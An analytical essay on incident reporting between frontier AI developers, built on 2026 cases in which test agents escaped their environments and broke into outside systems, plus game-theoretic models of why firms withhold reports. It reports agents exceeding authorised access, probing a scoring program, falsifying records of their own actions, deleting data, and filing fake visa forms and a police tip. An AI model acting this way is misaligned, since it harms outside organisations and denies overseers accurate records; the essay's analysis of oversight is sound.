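# Whether Shared Purpose Is Enough for Candid Incident Reporting Between AI Developers

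## What is candid incident reporting, and who would report to whom?

Incident reporting means telling others about a failure so that they can guard against the next one. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have run reporting schemes for decades. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are only starting to build theirs. They say they share the purpose of preventing serious harm from AI. It is an open question whether that is enough to make competing companies tell one another about their own mistakes.

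In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an AI agent whose maker the company could not yet name. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that within three days of that announcement, John Schulman of the rival developer Thinking Machines had asked for a detailed transcript and whether the agent in charge had known what its subagents were doing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, posted thirteen points to explore. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date and published it five weeks later. Its competitor Anthropic began searching its own test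 records two days after OpenAI's announcement, without waiting for the report. By the next day it had found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

### Incidents and near misses

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident. They proposed defining one by its effects, as an event that caused real-world harm (a harm event) or could have but did not (a near miss). They distinguish incidents from the conditions that lead to them. For example, a test machine with an unnoticed internet connection is a hazard, and it becomes part of an incident only when something happens through it.

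*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines incidents more narrowly, as events in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. If an agent left its test environment, touched nothing and stopped, Wei and Heim would count that as an incident provided harm could have followed. Under the narrower definition, a developer could have a year of such escapes and truthfully report no incidents. For AI developers, it makes sense to define an incident as an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its developer had authorised. A near miss remains an event that could have caused harm but did not, so an escape without damage can be both an incident and a near miss.

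Most of the information lies in near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that there are up to 300 near misses for each harm event, whereas the hospital study implies about four harmless events for each harmful one. The figures presumably differ so much because they depend on what people bother to count, but in both, harmless events outnumber harmful ones. Nobody has a comparable ratio for AI.

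Near misses are also nearly invisible from outside because, unlike harm events, they have no victim who can complain, sue or publish, and they may leave no trace except in the developer's own logs and its staff's memory. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, and that on-call staff let the evaluation continue after a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Outsiders learned of this in August. If OpenAI had passed on the May observation, Anthropic might have begun its search about eight weeks sooner, though this is speculation, and OpenAI's own staff had not recognized the observation's significance.

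METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests that little information about incidents reaches outsiders. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from its own tests and 24 from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Companies gave METR the other two anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The number of cases per company mostly reflects which companies publish, so it can't be used to judge whose agents behave worst.

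### Four tests of candour

A candid report is prompt and complete, and it includes the reporter's own errors. It should also be useful to the peer who receives it, since the point of telling a peer is to let them act.

The speed of a report can be measured from when an incident happened or from when the developer identified it. Anthropic published six days after identifying its incidents and more than three months after the earliest of them. The six days bear on its candour and the three months on its monitoring, and a developer could do well on one and badly on the other. Faster reports also tend to be less complete, so Wei and Heim suggest reporting severe incidents in phases, starting with a short early notice that the developer amends as it investigates. Hugging Face did roughly this when it published a disclosure within days and listed what it did not yet know.

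A report's length is a poor guide to its completeness. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that OpenAI did not say in its first notice what data the agents had accessed, for how long, or which software was at fault. The later technical report ran to 37 pages. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings of May and June fall outside that week and are public because OpenAI included them in its own report.

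A report can describe everything the AI system did without admitting error, because it can leave out what the company decided. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted by Axios. Anthropic listed checks that it and its evaluation partner could have made, and invoked the "blameless postmortem", software engineers' practice of studying a failure without looking for a culprit. In the same post, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, and contrasted them with OpenAI's. That may well be right, but Anthropic had the most to gain from the comparison.

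A report can be useful well before it is complete. OpenAI's first notice was thin, but it was enough to prompt Anthropic to go through 141,006 test runs. Anthropic needed to know only that a supposedly sealed test can leak, not the details of OpenAI's leak, which had a different cause from Anthropic's. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence and described the further layers it was adding. Some reports are long but contain nothing that a peer could check in its own systems.

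An invented event shows the difference between a bare notification and a candid report. Suppose that a developer sends one of these two messages on 5 March:

> On 3 March an AI system in internal use took an unauthorised action that affected one outside company. The company's service is running again and we are investigating.

> On 3 March an agent we had told to cut our own computing costs also shut down eleven of a partner's servers, taking down the partner's booking service for four hours. We heard about it from the partner; our monitoring raised no alarm. The agent could reach those servers because we had given it a copy of an engineer's account. On 11 February a colleague saw the same agent stop two machines outside its task, and we closed the ticket as a fluke. Anyone who runs agents on copied staff accounts should check what those accounts can reach. We do not yet know why the agent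 took the partner's servers for ours, and we will write again by 20 March.

The short message is true and just as prompt as the long one, but no other developer could act on it. Peers need the long message's sentence about copied accounts, while the partner's lawyers would like to have its sentence about the February ticket. A developer that wants to avoid the lawyers can easily do so by sending the short message. The law may not require more. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, concludes that the state laws of California, Illinois and New York require "little more than a summary" even when an event triggers them, and that this event probably did not.

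### Sharing, reporting and response

People use "reporting" loosely for several activities. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in May 2026, distinguishes three of them. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table condenses the paper's comparison.

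| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security across the field | Containment and repair |
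| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In the invented case, getting the partner's servers running again is response, a notice to a state office is incident reporting, and a warning to other developers about copied accounts is information sharing. The long message as a whole is an account of the sender's own failure, written for competitors. It fits none of the columns well and falls somewhere between information sharing and incident reporting, because it goes to peers, as sharing does, but was triggered by a particular event, which the Forum treats as the mark of incident reporting.

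The Forum assigns near misses mainly to voluntary sharing because, it argues, many will not meet the threshold for a formal report and overly broad legal duties would discourage early warnings. It also advises against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties, since companies would then limit what they share. The Forum's members would bear these duties, so its advice can be discounted somewhat. But Wei and Heim reach a related conclusion from nine other industries. They find that systems designed both for learning and for holding companies to account are rare, because fines deter the people whose reports are needed for learning. Under the Forum's approach, reporting of the events that outsiders are least able to see would depend largely on the developer's goodwill. The Forum limits its own role to voluntary sharing, stating in slides for a workshop two days after the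 brief that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". NIST (2026), the US standards institute, published the slides under the same title as the brief.

### Four routes, and what each one costs

A developer can report an incident directly to a peer, which is quick and sometimes the only way the facts come out. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. But Hugging Face was the victim, and telling a rival is harder. A rival learns where the reporting developer is weak and, unless the two have an agreement, can freely pass the story on. Antitrust law adds uncertainty about what competitors may discuss.

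The report can go instead to a body that passes on the lesson. That body can de-identify the report by removing whatever would show who sent it. This protects the reporter less among six member companies than it would in an industry of hundreds, since a few technical details may be enough to guess the source. Much depends on whether the body is a third-party receiver, one that neither punishes nor competes with the reporter. METR comes close to being one, while the Forum is a less clear case because its members compete with one another. The reporter still has to trust the body's discretion and security.

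Reports to a government expose the developer to penalties, and perhaps to the later use of its own words in court. Wei and Heim observe that agencies without regulatory powers cannot punish developers and so may find it easier to win their trust. They also note that firms that fear litigation may keep fewer records of what went wrong. Covino and colleagues found no US federal requirement to report incidents with internal models, so for now reporting them to the government depends on state law and the developer's choice.

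Publishing an incident report reaches every peer, including those outside any reporting group, and is how Anthropic got its warning. It also reaches customers, attackers, journalists and prosecutors. Axios reports that by late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face case, and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI could hardly have avoided this by staying silent, because Hugging Face had already gone to the public and to law enforcement. But a developer might avoid such scrutiny by staying silent about a near miss that nobody else has noticed.

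### What might make a developer candid anyway

Five possible causes of candid reporting recur in the older industries and in the arguments about AI. Actual cases mix them, so it helps to ask what we would expect to see if each were the only cause.

If shared purpose is enough, developers should tell rivals about near misses that no outsider could discover, even if they have no legal protection and the disclosure does them some harm. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appealed to shared purpose when he said in OpenAI's notice that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. Shared purpose is easy to confuse with shared fate, where one developer's accident damages them all. Shared fate gives even a selfish developer a reason to help its rivals avoid accidents, but it also gives all of them a reason to keep an accident quiet once it has happened.

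Shared history means years of dealings in which each party has seen what the other does with bad news. If it is the main source of candour, companies should tell old partners more than they tell newcomers who profess the same aim. The AI companies are young, although their people often know each other well (Schulman co-founded OpenAI before he joined its competitor). Community norms are a profession's expectations, backed by loss of standing for people who conceal incidents. If these norms matter most, people's candour should depend more on their profession than on their employer. OpenAI gave a detailed account of the case at Black Hat, a conference of security specialists, three weeks before its technical report appeared, which at least suggests that professional norms played a part.

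The two main forms of legal protection are safe harbours, which reduce or remove penalties for those who report under set conditions, and legal privilege, which keeps a document from being demanded or used as evidence in court. If fear of liability holds reports back, they should become more frequent and more frank once the law offers these protections, even though nobody's purpose has changed.

The last candidate explanation is detection with sanctions, where a developer reports because it expects others to find out and punish it for staying silent. If so, developers should be less candid when discovery is unlikely. OpenAI's disclosure doesn't help distinguish this explanation from shared purpose, because the victim had already published. Anthropic's is a somewhat better test, because the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Discovery was still possible,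 though, because OpenAI's notice had by then drawn attention to every developer's tests, and an outside partner that had supplied the environments where Anthropic's incidents began might have found the same traces.

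## How candid have AI developers been about their own incidents?

In 2026, AI developers were candid about some of their incidents, but often only after failing to notice them for months. In the best-documented cases, OpenAI and Anthropic published within days of understanding what had happened, but their first accounts left out much of what later proved most serious. Google commented only after a newspaper asked. The table lists the main cases, with delays measured to the developer's first public statement unless otherwise noted.

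| Case | Event | Developer knew | Who spoke first in public | Delay in days | Cause and fault in the developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 1 from discovery, 8–10 from the event | Little at first; detailed causes and some fault on 26 August |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 30 from discovery to telling the government | Apology for the late notice; cause unknown |
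| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 6 from discovery, 91–120 from the earliest event | Detailed, with some fault; Anthropic later withdrew part of its explanation |
| Anthropic: a fourth incident | January | August or September | Anthropic, September | Unknown from discovery, at least 213 from the event | Brief |
| Anthropic: model in a UK government test | Unknown | Unknown | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | Unknown | Anthropic stressed the permissive test conditions |
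| Meta: a company hacked in a safety test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google: Gemini and three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Google, after a press enquiry | Nearly 60 | Unknown |
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | Press and State Department, 9 October | About 10 from discovery, 39–161 from the events | Types of behaviour, but no count of incidents |
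| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Philadelphia police, 9 October | 11 from discovery, 83 from the event | As above |
| Trajectory Labs: agents on Epoch AI's website | October | Unknown | Both organisations on the same day, by 13 November | Unknown from discovery, at most 43 from the event | Detailed, including a lapse in supervision |

The Meta row is based on a remark in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Trajectory Labs evaluates AI models and does not develop them, but its case is a useful comparison because it published voluntarily.

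### Slow to notice, quicker to tell

In the longest delays in the table, most of the time passed before the developer knew about the incident. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that on 18 July a Claude model being tested invented a sighting near the scene of an unsolved murder and submitted it to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. PJ Media is a partisan outlet, but Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives the same sequence. The two accounts differ on the dates of the visa applications that another model sent to the US State Department. PJ Media dates most of them to August 2025, whereas HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places all of them in 2026, which fits Hoefer's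 account better.

A developer that does not look for incidents has none to report, so poor monitoring can look like a clean record. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, made this complaint to Anthropic about its three break-ins, writing that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

It is harder to say when OpenAI knew. Its technical report describes a third warning sign, after those of late May and 27 June. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI told JFrog, the software's maker, about the vulnerability on 6 July and resumed its own tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the agents were communicating through an improvised message board, or understand what that meant.

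The delay is one day if counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, 16 days if counted from 5 July, and about 56 if counted from the first warning, around 26 May. One day is the fair figure for the break-in itself, which had not happened before 11 July. But the earlier events were also incidents, and JFrog is the only outsider OpenAI says it told about them at the time. OpenAI could hardly have warned its rivals about something its own leaders had not grasped.

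In the Medicare and Google cases, the developers knew about the incidents well before they disclosed them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the Medicare portal, waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Fischer and Presta also write that after Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A company can have honest reasons to investigate before disclosing an incident, but victims need to be told early.

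Anthropic has also waited months to disclose a known failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. An outsider alerted Anthropic in April, and it contained the problem within 90 minutes. Anthropic disclosed the case publicly in September, in a report that also corrected an earlier safety report. The case is not an AI incident in the sense used in the table, because people misused the models, but the delay of about five months was much longer than the six days Anthropic took in July.

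### What the fuller accounts added

OpenAI's later accounts made the Hugging Face case look less like a sudden accident, because they included the three early warnings and earlier contact with Hugging Face. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token, and on 26 May other agents used more exposed user tokens to set up a repository there. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July break-in. In July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer account at a second company, which OpenAI does not name, to store material for the attack.

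In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found OpenAI's report notably less technical than the one Hugging Face published on 29 July. Hugging Face included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI provided almost nothing but text and a timeline. OpenAI also left out the prompt it had given the agents and the example agent messages its staff had shown at the Black Hat conference.

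Anthropic's July post was fuller than OpenAI's first notice, and it needed more correction. In September, Anthropic published a long reassessment that changed the story in several ways:

- In July it had reported three incidents. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that its first search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.
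- It had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. It now said that the models had reasoned with a bias towards that conclusion and had been reckless.
- It had drawn "cautious optimism" partly from the fact that its newest model stopped once it recognised a real target. When Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most runs, so the stop may have been luck.
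- It had said that another model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. It now added that this model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

All four changes made the incidents look worse. That does not necessarily mean Anthropic deliberately understated them in July. It explained that it had relied on a quick search and a preliminary analysis because it wanted to disclose soon, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Publicly retracting its most flattering explanation was candid, and it is hard to find a clearer example in the year's record. Still, the July post shows that the reassuring parts of a quick report deserve the least trust.

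The retraction was also partly prompted by questions from members of the House. In a public letter dated 10 August, Rep. Casar and other members asked Anthropic 17 questions (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). They asked whether it had tested the models' professed beliefs by any means besides reading their transcripts, and noted that Anthropic's own research had found the reasoning in such transcripts incomplete. Anthropic's reply of 24 August mentioned follow-up experiments but, according to Casar, gave very little information about the results.

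The October disclosure was less complete than the September one. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic listed four types of unintended behaviour and described their real-world impact as minimal. It withheld the names of the outside entities, at the request of some of them. 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, citing the Washington Post, adds that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents it had found, so other developers can't tell whether such mistakes are rare or routine. Sydney Von Arx, head of the safety group Nightingale Collective, called the disclosure insufficient and urged Anthropic to look further into the causes.

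### What the outside investigators could see

Outsiders have examined only part of OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent on OpenAI's premises. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

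From about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. This matters for future reports because developers reconstruct incidents from these records.

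The investigators learned much less about OpenAI's staff than about the agents. Wijk and colleagues say their review period formally began on 26 June, earlier than Fortune reported, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. So they could explain why agents attacked Hugging Face, but the public has only OpenAI's word for why staff let the tests continue after the June alarm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues more generally that the limited scope of voluntary investigations has left important questions open.

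OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had contained more than a hundred. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. One gap marked in the web version published by Redwood Research concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model behind most of the attack. Apart from OpenAI's restrictions, the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

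In a footnote to their report, Wijk and colleagues write that they were conscious a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But depending on future invitations puts investigators in an awkward position, and Wijk and colleagues deserve credit for admitting that it influenced the report.

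Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows staff to share confidential information. This brings METR closer to the access it considers necessary, which, according to The Decoder, means running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

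### Exposure or an emerging norm?

One reading of these cases is that developers disclose incidents when someone else has exposed them. CNA, a broadcaster, reported in November that AI firms had often disclosed incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The order of disclosure in the table also seems to fit this reading, as Hugging Face spoke before OpenAI did, and Google spoke only after a newspaper called. According to 24h, Anthropic published its October report hours after the Philadelphia police had criticised the company for the late notice.

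The order of events can mislead, however. The Philadelphia police knew where the tip came from because Anthropic had told them two days earlier. Anthropic had also contacted the State Department before the visa applications became news. In the UK case, the AI Security Institute was running the test, so it had the facts first. KRDO, a US broadcaster, quotes Anthropic's reply that it was still gathering details. Nobody had exposed the three July break-ins. Of the cases with a usable history, only OpenAI's at Hugging Face and Google's clearly fit the view that developers disclose incidents after being exposed, and OpenAI did not know that it was responsible when Hugging Face spoke.

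On the other reading, one disclosure leads rivals to search their own logs and come forward, and a norm begins to form. Anthropic's conduct fits this reading well. It started its search because of OpenAI's announcement, commended OpenAI for publishing and urged other labs to carry out similar reviews. It then kept widening the search, and found the visa forms and the police tip when it began to look for less severe cases. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms after OpenAI's.

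Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, offer some evidence of candour outside the big developers. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) recounts that agents in a Trajectory test searched Epoch's live website for benchmark answers, tried to break in and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, although no regulator required it to. But Neely argues that each organisation was disciplined by the certainty that the other would publish, so even this case does not show whether the candour came from a norm or from the threat of exposure.

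The evidence that developers have a norm of disclosing their own incidents comes mainly from Anthropic, and one company's practice is not yet a norm. Google spoke only after a journalist asked, which suggests that developers do not generally feel obliged to disclose. A better sign is that disclosures have begun to set a standard for later ones. After OpenAI gave METR access, Anthropic did so on broader terms, and Casar asked Anthropic to commit to a report as detailed as OpenAI's. But Casar is a politician putting pressure on a developer, and a norm among developers would require them to hold one another to it.

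In the published accounts, developers told victims, suppliers and authorities about incidents before they told the public, but no account shows a developer telling a rival first. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, a day before its announcement. Anthropic told its evaluation partner, Irregular, and tried to reach the three organisations on 27 July, three days before its own announcement. When someone stole one of its access keys, METR similarly alerted the AI company concerned (METR, 2026). The House members asked Anthropic directly whether it had shared information about the July incidents with other developers. Casar's second letter lists Anthropic's reporting protocols among the matters the company had not fully answered.

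Developers may have warned each other privately without any public record. But Anthropic says it began its review in response to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed publicly, which suggests that no earlier private warning had prompted one. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in environments built by the same partner. Any other developer using those environments had an urgent reason to know about the break-ins on 24 July, but could not read about them publicly until 30 July.

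### What disclosure brought

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Union's AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it remains unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the break-in. Anthropic's July post prompted the letters from Congress. Casar called Anthropic's answers insufficient, objected that it had not released the logs, and said it was not taking the incidents seriously enough.

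Officials used their strongest language about some of the mildest incidents. The State Department had processed none of the visa applications, and a spam filter had caught the police tip before any detective saw it. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI policy, described the incidents Anthropic had brought to it as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that the Force demanded immediate and full transparency from Anthropic and redress for those affected. The Force told all AI companies that notification was "not optional" but specified no penalties. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that, at its first formal meeting, the Force assigned an official to build a reporting system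 and did not discuss new laws or rules.

Officials had good reason to object to the delays, but most of the delay came before Anthropic knew of the events. The agencies learned of them because Anthropic searched old transcripts for minor cases and then told the agencies. A developer watching this could conclude that it should monitor its tests better and report sooner, or that it is safer not to search. In September, before the White House's reaction, Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If it continues to publish minor cases that no outsider has noticed, that will be stronger evidence of candour than its response to OpenAI's announcement in July.

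## Why would a developer hold back?

A developer that reports its own failure suffers nearly all the bad consequences of reporting, while others get most of the benefit. That could keep companies quiet even if all of them sincerely wanted to prevent harm.

### What a candid report costs

People harmed by an incident can sue, and a candid report gives them evidence. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) observes that lawsuits follow the disclosure of a cyberattack almost automatically. AI developers can't count on insurers to pay for the worst cases. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, that it could be sued over harm caused by its models and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

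Regulators can also use a report to decide what to investigate, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports both drew official scrutiny. Regulators would presumably be harsher if they learned of an incident from someone else, so the prospect of scrutiny discourages reporting most when the developer could otherwise keep the incident quiet.

A useful report can show rivals how a developer builds its systems as well as how they failed. To explain why an agent misbehaved, the developer may have to describe its training or reveal an unreleased model. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers share information about risks, harms and safeguards, including near misses, with other developers, but share details of training and deployment only with governments. They admit that the two categories overlap, since a technique for aligning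 a model can also be part of what makes it capable. The cause of an incident may well belong to both categories.

A developer may hold back because it fears losing customers. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) cites the online retailer Egghead.com, where customer backlash over a hack in 2000 contributed to the company's eventual bankruptcy. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could damage its reputation however the court case ends, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The dispute is not an AI incident, but a company that fears losing customers over a court case will probably fear losing some over a hack.

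Investors who learn of an incident may sell their shares or pay less for new ones. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites media reports that value Anthropic at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, so a 1% fall would be a loss of at least $15 billion. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* finds that the market's reaction to a company's first publicly disclosed hack is short-lived, but even a brief fall could be expensive for a company about to sell shares.

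The prospectus contains more than 90 pages of risks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that it cites Anthropic's recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous systems can do. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) describes this as an unusual amount of attention to risk. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger to sound normal. Both may be right, because a prospectus can describe general risks at length without giving the kind of detail that a peer could use. But the coming share sale did not stop Anthropic from publishing its September reassessment and its October disclosure in the weeks before the filing.

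### Most of the benefit goes to others

A developer benefits from reporting an incident because its peers may spot a cause it missed. Gal-Or and Ghose also point out that reporting a breach to a central body can show customers that a firm takes security seriously. But rivals can learn from the report without having to share anything in return, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's first notice. A company that learns from others' reports without sharing its own is free riding.

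In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on security and can share what they learn. In the simplest version, shared knowledge replaces a firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 on its own, and sharing gives the other firm half the value of a firm's spending. If both share, each spends 6.67, gets another 3.33 in value from its partner and is as safe as before for a third less money. If one firm then stops sharing, it needs to spend only 5, while its partner must go back to 10. The partner now gains nothing by sharing, and if it stops too, both spend 10. Gordon and colleagues prove that when firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything.

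This model has no customers or lawyers, and sharing costs nothing. A firm gains from silence only because its partner, without help, spends more and passes on half of that as well. Adding the costs of a candid report would make silence even more attractive.

Gordon and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, sharing never raises a firm's security spending but can make the firm either more or less secure. In one of their examples, a firm that could lose 100 cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because its spending falls by more than its expected loss rises. The public would be worse off, however, if the breach were an AI accident that harmed people outside both firms.

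Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. When a firm shares information, it risks a leak that sends some of its customers to its rival. But customers also have more confidence in a firm when they know its rival is helping it. Because of this added confidence, sharing by one firm leads the other to share and invest more, as long as one firm's investment doesn't take too many customers from the other. Larger firms share more, and so do firms with similar products, because sharing softens price competition. When one firm shares, its rival gains demand and raises its price, which lets the first firm raise its own. If help from a rival made customers less confident, neither firm would share anything.

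Frontier AI developers are large and sell fairly similar products, so in this model they should share readily. But the model's assumption about customers is doubtful here. A bank might well buy more security software because the vendors pool what they know. A bank seems less likely to buy more from Anthropic because OpenAI told Anthropic about an escaped agent, and if the bank heard about the escape, it might trust both companies less.

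Gordon and colleagues assume that neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach, and note that such a profit would itself be a reason to withhold information. Among AI developers, one company's accident could send customers to its rivals, or it could bring suspicion and new rules down on all of them. Small incidents are probably more likely to move customers, and large ones to harm the whole industry. If so, a developer has more reason to help its rivals avoid large incidents than small ones.

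### What repeated dealings can do

Free riding is less attractive when the same companies deal with each other year after year. Suppose two developers each have one incident a year. A developer loses c by reporting its own incident and gains b from the other's report. Each values next year's gains at a fraction d of this year's. If one withholds a report, there is a probability q that the other notices and they stop sharing for good.

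Withholding saves c this year. It also risks all the later years of cooperation, which bring a net gain of b − c each and are together worth d(b − c)/(1 − d) today. The developer does better to report as long as

c ≤ d·q·(b − c)/(1 − d).

The table shows how likely notice has to be when b is 3 and d is 0.9.

| Cost of reporting (c) | Lowest chance of notice (q) at which reporting pays |
|---|---|
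| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 0.56 |
| 2.7 | 1.00 |

If reporting an incident costs more than 2.7, even certain detection is not enough to keep developers reporting. Below that, lower legal costs can make up for weak detection. At a cost of 2.5, developers have to notice 56% of withheld incidents to keep each other reporting, but if a change in the law cuts the cost to 1, they need to notice only 6%. Lower legal costs matter most for near misses, which outsiders rarely notice.

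A developer is also more likely to hold back if it values the future less. If d is 0.5 instead of 0.9, even a developer that would lose only 1 by reporting will hold back unless the chance of being noticed is at least 50%. A developer might discount the future that heavily if it expects the race to build more capable AI to be settled within a few years.

In this game, shared purpose has the same effect as making a report less damaging to the developer. Suppose a developer values a benefit to its rival at a third of the same benefit to itself. A report that loses the developer 2.5 and gains the rival 3 then counts as a loss of only 1.5, and the required chance of notice falls from 0.56 to 0.11. With no chance of notice, shared purpose would be enough only if the developer valued its rival's benefit at five-sixths of its own or more, which is a lot to expect of a competitor.

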